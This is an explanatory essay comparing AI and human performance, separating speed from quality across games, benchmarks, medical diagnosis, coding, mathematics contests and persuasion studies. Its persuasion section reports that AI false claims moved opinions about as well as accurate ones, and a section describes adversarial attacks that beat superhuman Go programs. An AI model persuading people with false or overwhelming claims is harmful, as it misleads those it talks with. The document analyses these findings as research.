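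The researchers then reduced AlphaZero's time but not its opponents'. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time. With a hundredth, or less than two minutes per game plus 0.15 seconds per move, it won 46% of its games against Elmo.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. When it had a tenth of Stockfish's time, it won after examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions, so it must have been much better at judging positions or at choosing which ones to examine. However, it needed far more arithmetic for each position. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and could not have used such chips. The programs therefore had different amounts of computing power even with equal time.

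The opponents were also machines. Even with a hundredth of the time, AlphaZero could examine about 9,000 positions in the 0.15 seconds added for each move, far more than any person. The experiment shows that a better player can make up for a large disadvantage in speed, but it does not show how well AlphaZero would play if it had to examine positions as slowly as a grandmaster does.

Limits on a machine's speed during play also don't account for how fast it trained. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to play that many. In each position, the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, and training adjusted the network to predict the search's move. The improved network then made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. The network keeps what it learned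 from the search even when the search is later switched off.

In these games, developers turned a speed advantage into quality during training, with the rules as a perfect verifier.

### Video games and fast hands

In a real-time video game, players act at the same time, so a faster player can beat one with better plans. StarCraft II players use a mouse and keyboard to build bases and command armies of dozens of units. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals did.

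Players who studied the recordings objected that AlphaStar's average action rate understated its speed in battle. It exceeded 1,000 actions per minute in short bursts, and unlike human clicks, nearly all of its actions were precise and useful. It could pull individual damaged units out of fights on several fronts at once. Most of the winning versions could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. Komincz later beat a version that had to use the camera.

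DeepMind then worked with Wünsch on fairer limits. The new AlphaStar had to use a camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. It played on the game's public European servers under anonymous accounts. In 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8% of active ranked players.

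The capped AlphaStar was an excellent player, but no one showed that it was better than the best people. DeepMind had also retrained the program and made it play all three factions, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure how much the bursts contributed. The critics were probably right that the early wins were weak evidence about strategy.

OpenAI put a different limit on OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. In 2018 it increased the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, close to a person's. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

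OpenAI Five's win over the best team in the world is stronger evidence of superhuman quality than AlphaStar's ladder ranking. But OpenAI allowed only 17 of Dota 2's more than one hundred heroes, which removed much of what professionals know. The program also received positions, distances and health as exact numbers, while people had to judge them from a screen, and delaying its reactions did not remove that advantage. By the time of the match, OpenAI Five had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

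### Did the machines find better ideas?

An experiment with AlphaGo Zero comes close to answering this question. Its developers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players, then gave both versions 0.4 seconds of search per move. Within a day of training, the version that learned from its own games was beating the one that learned from people. It was the better player even though it predicted fewer professional moves correctly (49% against 54%). Both had the same time to calculate, so the difference must have come from what they had learned.

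The public saw the same thing in one move of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the 37th of the second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a person would play it at 1 in 10,000. A year later Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

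Ke Jie's verdict seems too harsh, because the programs also rediscovered much of what people knew. AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer new variations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that AlphaZero's network had developed many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not already have. They note that a machine's superhuman ability could come from raw computing power, from new ways of reasoning about familiar knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack. Grandmasters would learn very little from a move that works only because of an enormous calculation, since they couldn't repeat the calculation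 in another position. An idea should carry over to new positions, so the researchers tested whether grandmasters could learn one.

Researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, and searched its network for patterns of activity that were stronger throughout the better line. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, and kept it only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play similar positions and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, most players would keep attacking a weakened king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back and began to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan was the only one that kept its advantage.

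Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve positions built around the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried new positions. Schut and colleagues report that the results "suggest an improvement" in finding AlphaZero's moves, and the players' comments showed that they understood its plans. The concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against usual chess principles.

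The experiment makes it likely that AlphaZero had ideas as well as calculating power. But only four players took part, and they may have improved partly because they had practised that kind of puzzle. The researchers measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

Go offers evidence from many more players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after AlphaGo, and players more often chose moves nobody had played before. A summary on a Go forum, *AI makes humans better*, puts the share of games with innovative strategies at 62% in 2016 and 88% in 2018.

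Other things also changed in those years, so the timing alone does not show that AI was the cause. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment in which Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new Go programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that quality of play was fairly steady until a free program of the new type came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved much more than older ones.

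A weakness of these studies is that a program judges the moves, so a professional who memorises the favourite openings of a similar program will get better marks without understanding them. The machines may also have brought forward some discoveries that people would eventually have made. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites work on 300 years of Go games in which human moves gradually came to match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, and then did so much faster from 2017.

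### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. It won by exploiting weaknesses in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. Its best-known trick is to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

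The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and people could learn it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program, a score no professional could expect by playing normally. He had no help from a computer during the games.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions prepared by hand, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

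KataGo is still far better than any person at ordinary Go, but an amateur who knows where it goes wrong can beat it. Its rating did not reflect this weakness because a rating is an average over the opponents a player has met, and KataGo's opponents had not looked for this kind of mistake. More thinking time did not remove the weakness, because the search relied on a network that misjudged the positions.

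### What a claim of superhuman quality needs

To show that a machine has a higher ceiling than people, its developers should have it beat the best people with roughly the same time, information and number of actions, and let opponents search for its weaknesses. If experts can learn ideas from its work and use them elsewhere, that is good evidence that it has more than calculating power.

None of these programs has met the whole standard. AlphaGo Zero's network played within the human range without search, and the capped AlphaStar ranked below the very best players. OpenAI Five beat the champions with a human-like delay, but in a reduced version of the game. The evidence that machines have better ideas is strongest in Go and chess, where a program improved greatly by learning from its own games, with no increase in search time, and where professionals seem to have learned from the machines.

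This success would be difficult to repeat elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out exactly what position each move would produce and who had won at the end. A chemist has no rules that predict every reaction and has to run experiments. Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of its own strength at every stage, for as many games as its developers could run. Medicine and economic policy have no obvious equivalent, and a bad decision there can do harm, with results that may not be clear for years.

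Formal mathematics and programming contests are more like games than most fields are, because a computer can check many of the answers. Even there, someone has to supply problems that are hard enough to learn from but not too hard to solve. Outside such fields, people may struggle even to recognise a better idea. A Go player can test a strange new move in a few hundred games, but testing a strange new medical treatment requires a clinical trial. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems.

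## Why do benchmark scores rarely tell speed from quality?

Outside games, developers mostly compare language models with people on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Chess opponents play the same game, and a clock limits both, but on a benchmark the machine and the people usually get separate scores, often under different conditions. A higher score for the machine may mean that it did better work than any person could, that it did ordinary work in more subjects or with more attempts, or that the people had only ten minutes and no reference books.

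### Tests with an answer key

Most benchmarks score a machine by the share of its answers that match an answer key. The people who wrote the key had to know the answers, so a perfect score shows only that the machine can do what those people could already do together. A better answer than theirs would count as wrong because it wouldn't match the key.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. At the time, the best programs scored higher than people on six of them. One question asked what causes changes in the motion of a moving object, and the key counted "mass of the object" as right and "the object's mass" as wrong. Nobody could match the key on both answers by understanding the passage, but a program that has learned a dataset's patterns sometimes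 can.

*MMLU* is a widely used exam in 57 subjects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between AI and experts, cites an estimate that 6.5% of its questions contain errors. If each error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, someone who knew everything would score 93.5%, and a model could score 97% only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may mean that a model matches the answer key more closely, not that it knows more.

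Some high scores don't even show that a program can do the task. Declerck and colleagues describe tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Programs did surprisingly well on these tests without seeing the first sentence, because the people who wrote the false examples had tended to use words such as "not" and the programs had learned to rely on those words. On another benchmark, a program's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

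New questions prevent memorisation, but a test scored against an answer key still can't show that a system's work is better than the key. To show that, testers need tasks on which they can recognise good work without knowing the answer beforehand, such as chess games, formal proofs and programming tasks scored by how fast the code runs. An answer key is enough for testing speed, cost or breadth, since those advantages require only work as good as the key.

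### Doctors without their usual tools

A Microsoft study comparing doctors with AI shows how much the result can depend on the human baseline. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases only the findings requested. A second model compares the diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers add up the estimated price of the visits and tests.

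| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft's system, in which o3 plays a panel of five doctors who debate each step. The best physician scored 41%, lower than GPT-4o. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, because the models tended to do better on the recent cases.

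The physicians' working conditions matter more. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the published cases were online. This was sensible, but it meant the study measured what doctors could work out from memory, in an average of 11.8 minutes per case. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. They also gave one answer per case, whereas the most accurate version of MAI-DxO ran several panels and then chose a final diagnosis, which is a form of best-of-N.

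The study is therefore good evidence that these systems can outperform a generalist working alone without references. It couldn't have shown that they outperform a good hospital, because doctors had already established every diagnosis in the answer key. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their measurement of the physicians a "first-order approximation".

A randomised trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much search engines help. Each physician was asked to diagnose five cases. The control group got 11.5% right unaided and 28.0% with internet search, though some of that rise may have come from a second look. Physicians who had both the internet and RaDaR, a model trained on rare diseases, got 49.4% right in about the same time.

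Search multiplied the control group's score by about 2.4. If it had done the same for the physicians in the Microsoft study, they would have averaged about 48%, still well below o3's 78.6%. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of cases differ. It suggests that o3 would still have beaten individual generalists, but that the "four times more accurate than doctors" result was due to the study's rules.

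The obvious remedy is to use unpublished cases and let physicians work as they normally do, including consulting specialists. Researchers still often avoid this. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, physicians again worked alone under "closed-resource conditions".

Benchmarks of language understanding had even weaker human baselines. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a sample of 100 questions, which for one task was only 3% of the questions the programs had to answer. On another task, where programs had a clear lead, the people were paid an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had real evidence of superhuman language understanding, and that nobody had shown people to be better either.

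### One model against ten specialists

Suppose a test covers ten fields, with an equal number of questions in each. Ten specialists, one from each field, take the whole test. Each scores 90 in her own field and 20 in each of the other nine, so each averages 27. A model that scores 70 in every field has an average 43 points higher than any specialist's, even though it scores 20 points lower than the specialist in each field.

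The model has broader skills than any person, and an employer who could hire only one worker for all ten fields should choose it. But in each field, a specialist does better work. A panel in which each specialist answers only the questions in her own field would score 90. Adding fields makes individual people look even worse by comparison, although nobody's skill has changed. With a hundred fields, each specialist would average less than 21.

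*GPQA* (2023), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, mostly avoids this problem because it reports separate scores for specialists and outsiders. Specialists scored 65% in their own fields. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access. The best model at the time scored 39%, ahead of the outsiders and far behind the specialists, much like the model in the example. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the specialists' range within about a year.

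That was an advance over typical specialists, but it didn't show that a model could do better than the best ones. Without mistakes they later recognised, the specialists would have scored 74%, nine points higher, with no change in their knowledge. A model can also beat the specialists on average while losing to them in one of the three sciences.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, too many for any one person to master. A model could score higher than any person and still be worse at classics than classicists and at chemistry than chemists. To measure quality, testers would have to report each subject separately and compare the model with its specialists. Even then, the test would include only questions whose writers already knew the answers.

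Nori and colleagues raise the same issue in medicine when they ask whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". Both comparisons are useful. A village with one doctor may benefit greatly from a system that covers more of medicine than she does, while a teaching hospital needs to know whether the system is better than its own departments.

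### The ranking can change with the hours allowed

*RE-Bench* (2024) tested whether more time would change the result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. An agent is a language model that can use software tools and work through many steps by itself. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 meant matching a strong reference solution. Solutions better than the reference scored above 1.

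With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were split across several attempts, so this comparison also depended on how much each side gained from trying again.

The agents' advantage at two hours came mainly from speed, though that result alone would have made them look superhuman. In two hours, a person may do little more than understand the code and set up a first experiment, while an agent can write and test many variations. The experts' scores kept rising after the agents' had begun to level off.

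The agents also produced some excellent work, and in one task an agent found a faster solution than any of the experts did. Its typical runs were much less impressive, so an average can hide a system's best work. Dan Schwarz, a forecaster at FutureSearch, reports in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 – Not So Fast* (2025) that a group of forecasters estimated that the best human would score about 1.5 on these tasks. By that estimate, a system that averaged 1.1 would beat the reference solution but not the best person.

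These results are for agents from 2024, and later models can complete much longer tasks. Experts very probably now need more than eight hours to overtake agents, but finding out how much more, or whether they still overtake agents at all, would require a new comparison with the same time limits for both.

AI and human results in mathematical competitions have also become more comparable. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but they needed days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later, according to Margondai and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. But the limit applied only to hours, and a program,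 unlike a student, can follow many lines of reasoning at once.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known metric, the *time horizon*, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time, rather than how fast the model works. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

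A model with a horizon of 16 hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours. The horizon would be the same whether the model took ten minutes or three days. METR uses human time as a measure of difficulty, so the horizon doesn't measure how fast the model works or how long it can keep working.

The horizon also doesn't measure quality above the human level. A task counts as a success if the work meets a set standard, so brilliant work counts no more than adequate work. A task that no person can do can't be placed on the scale, because there is no human time for it. Schwarz adds that the human times come from "competent" people rather than from the best engineer at a leading AI company, who might finish the same tasks much sooner.

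A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose every extra minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the drop from 50% to 80% at roughly a factor of four, slightly more than this assumption implies. An employer who can't check the work would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

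Horizons have grown quickly. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This growth is strong evidence that models can do more of what skilled engineers do. But a system like A could reach even a month-long horizon by doing a month of competent work, without ever producing anything a good engineer couldn't.

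### Experts' preferences and a separate bill

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) separates quality from speed and cost better than most benchmarks do. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a legal document or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compare the model's version with an expert's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. They do not consider how much time or money each version took.

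In 2025, the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half the tasks, roughly three times the share for the previous year's models. OpenAI reported a share of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and has released stronger models since. These are OpenAI's own results, and Margondai and colleagues note limited agreement among the graders.

"As good as or better" includes ties. If a model wins 25% of comparisons, ties 35% and loses 40%, its share is 60% even though the expert wins more often. A win rate also doesn't show the size of the wins, and the opponent is one experienced professional rather than the best in the occupation. A high share is good evidence that a model's typical work is better than an experienced person's, but much weaker evidence about the best work either can do.

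OpenAI separately estimated that models could do such tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. Margondai and colleagues object that this counts only the time and cost of running the model. Someone also has to describe the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work.

Suppose an expert needs seven hours to write a report and a model needs five minutes, making the model 84 times faster. If the expert spends an hour checking each of the model's reports, finds half of them unusable and rewrites those herself, the average time per report is about four hours and 35 minutes. That is only about 1.5 times faster than the expert working alone. If 90% of the reports were usable, the process would be nearly 4 times faster. If all of them were usable, it would be only 6.5 times faster, because checking would still take an hour. Improving the quality of the model's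 work therefore saves far more time than making the model faster, until checking takes up most of the remaining time.

### A like-for-like protocol

To separate the advantages properly, testers could do the following:

1. Set new tasks on which work can score higher than anything people have already produced.
2. Recruit specialists in each field, pay them well and let them use their normal tools.
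3. Fix the time, money, tools and number of attempts for each side, and repeat the test with several different limits.
4. Have judges compare the work without knowing who or what produced it.
5. Report each side's typical and best work, with the number of people and attempts behind it.
6. Keep giving the experts more time until their work stops improving.

Repeating the test at different limits matters because an expert and a model can't usefully be given both equal time and equal money. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a limit of $10 per task buys six minutes of her time, but it might buy thousands of attempts by a model. With equal hours, a fast model can still try far more ideas. Any single limit gives one side an advantage, and repeating the test shows how that advantage changes with the limit.

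The number of attempts also matters, because best-of-N scoring favours the side that makes more of them. Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing each person's results, so that readers can find the best human score as well as the average.

These invented results come from a test of plans for making molecules, on the same scale as before:

| Hours per plan | Typical expert | Best expert | Program's typical plan | Program's best plan |
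|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 55 | 70 | 80 |
| 10 | 65 | 85 | 74 | 86 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 75 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 101 | 75 | 87 |

After one hour, the program's typical plan beats the best expert's. After ten hours, the best expert has almost caught up with the program's best plan, and after a hundred she is well ahead. Both have nearly stopped improving by then, so her ceiling is about 101 and the program's is about 87. The program has a large speed advantage over the best expert but no quality advantage. It would have had a quality advantage too if its best plans had levelled off at 120.

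The last step of the protocol is the most expensive. Few companies will pay a leading chemist to spend a thousand hours on a test, and in some fields the expert would need years. Testers can stop earlier, but then they can claim only that the machine did better work than people could within the time allowed.

### A formula for beating expert groups

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, turns part of this comparison into a formula. He sorts tasks into families and scores each piece of work from 0 to 1. The AI and a group of human experts attempt the same tasks under "identical constraints". For each family, he then calculates a standardised margin:

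margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the family, and *s* is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two scores. Chojecki suggests counting a margin of at least 2 as superhuman. For superintelligence, he requires such a margin in every family and sets several other conditions, including one on cost and throughput, which he measures separately.

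The formula's strengths are that it compares the AI with groups of experts rather than individuals, and that it does this separately for each family. The model that scored 70 in all ten fields would have a negative margin in every one.

Its main weakness is the √*n*. The bottom half of the fraction is a *standard error*, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the AI leads by 0.01 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1:

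| Tasks in the family | Lead | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

The AI is no better in the last row than in the first. A large margin means testers can be confident that the AI has a lead, but the lead may be too small to matter. Dividing by *s* alone would measure the size of the lead better, and would give 0.1 in all three rows. Testers could report that figure alongside the margin.

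The formula also uses average scores, so it would miss System B. If the nine poorer plans in every ten average 60 and the tenth scores 120, the overall average is 66, far below the best chemist's 100. If testers give the top score of 1 to the best known human work, B's plan of 120 would also receive the same mark as the chemist's 100. Chojecki also allows the best automated systems to replace the expert groups, in which case the formula would no longer compare a system with people. His paper is theoretical, and he did not use the formula to test any real system.

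## Where do language models exceed the best human work?

Most of the strongest results of 2025 and 2026 show that language models work faster or more cheaply than experts. Mathematics provides the clearest signs that they can surpass the best human work, because models have solved problems there that had been open for decades. Speed and quality are harder to separate in contests and conversations with a time limit, because a faster participant gets more done.

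### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release computer memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from forgetting to release memory or releasing it twice. Another language, Rust, prevents most such mistakes automatically, so in May 2026 Sumner had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was not yet public, translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

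Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the rewrite took a model 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The model was therefore about 33 times faster in calendar time, but its cost advantage was probably much smaller. If each engineer had cost $250,000 for the year, the model would have been four to five times cheaper, not counting Sumner's time supervising it.

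Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tested it on three files. Then up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others reviewed the result for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. When the process went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

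The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the model took about two days to produce a first complete translation, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of that code worked, and fixing it took longer than writing it. The model spent most of the remaining time on about 16,000 compile errors, and then on failures in Bun's test suite.

The test suite made the project possible. Sumner's team had written it in a third language, so it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig version. It makes more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems, and the new program passed all of them before Sumner accepted it. He later learned of 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one case, a single line of Zig both updated a list and checked the result. Rust leaves checks of that type out of the finished program, so the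 update was lost too, although the version developers use for testing still worked.

Sumner has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The year of human work is his own estimate, and nobody will do the job by hand to test it. Willison (2026), a software developer, provides outside evidence that the port is in use. He searched Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new version of Bun.

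The new Bun runs 2% to 5% faster than the old one and fixes 128 bugs, but much of that improvement comes from Rust itself and from work the team did after the port. A port succeeds if the new program behaves like the old one, so the task gave the model little chance to show that it could do better work than experts. Three good engineers could have done the port, but Sumner was not willing to stop other work on Bun for a year, so it happened only because the model was faster.

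### Contests with a time limit

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three students five hours to solve a set of problems. At the 2025 world finals, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11. The models did what no student team managed in five hours, but the problem setters had already solved all 12 themselves.

The International Mathematical Olympiad has the same limitation. Some students already get full marks, so a program can at best tie with them. Margondai and colleagues give Gemini Deep Think's 2025 gold medal more weight than most claims about AI, because the organisers certified it and the problems were new. But five students got full marks that year, seven points more than the model, and students got full marks again in 2026.

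The Japanese company AtCoder runs programming contests, some of which set optimisation problems for which nobody knows the best answer, such as steering a group of robots around a grid in as few moves as possible. An AI's solution could therefore score higher than any person's. Przemysław Dębiak won AtCoder's ten-hour world final in July 2025, and OpenAI's entry came second. That December, an agent built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a shorter AtCoder contest against hundreds of people.

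AtCoder's contests can show whether a program's solutions are better than people's, but only within the time allowed. Contestants can score any solution themselves, so a program can test many more variations than a person can in the same time. Dębiak's win suggests that over ten hours this advantage did not yet make up for his better ideas. Nobody has run a month-long contest to see whether people would pull further ahead.

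### Is AI more persuasive, or does it just type faster?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with some of the best human persuaders and then tested whether speed explained the difference. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in opinion relative to participants who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

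| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were highly accomplished and competed under favourable conditions. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The lead in the last row comes from a separate analysis, in which the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.

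When the researchers estimated each person's effect, the AI beat the best individual in the study as well as the typical expert. The best of the 275 people was four points below the AI's average.

But the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began sending them in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers therefore ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. This eliminated its estimated lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers changed delay and length together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

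Longer replies leave room for more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The groups of people and models that made more claims changed more minds, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver.

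The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them. Either the debaters chose better claims or they also persuaded people in some other way.

False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of that partner's claims were false. Adding claims can therefore make a conversation more persuasive without making its arguments better.

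The AI did better than anyone in the study if we judge whole conversations only by how far they moved the other person. But its lead disappeared at human speed, so it fits the evidence better to separate quality from time and say that the AI was about as good as a coached champion and much faster. Some of the human slowness also came from the test itself. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and the debaters couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with a library of prepared answers would be faster.

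Speed may still be decisive in practice. A debater who needs a day to write a long reply as good as a model's will usually be too late, because people rarely wait that long for the next message in a conversation.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers didn't test a slowed AI this time, so it's unclear whether speed explains the difference.

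The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The results come from paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone they know.

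### Problems with no answer key

Unsolved problems in mathematics have no answer key, but a computer can check solutions written as formal proofs. Many AI companies and researchers now use Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them that had been "open for decades". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but not new mathematics.

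Bloom later helped build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom selected from the 652 problems on his site still unsolved in August 2026. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, and no internet access or human help.

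OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Having to use Lean probably lowers the scores. A person would write a proof in ordinary mathematical language and cite known results, but a model has to derive in Lean any result that Lean's library lacks. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, which runs the test, describes an earlier AI proof about distances between points in a plane. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

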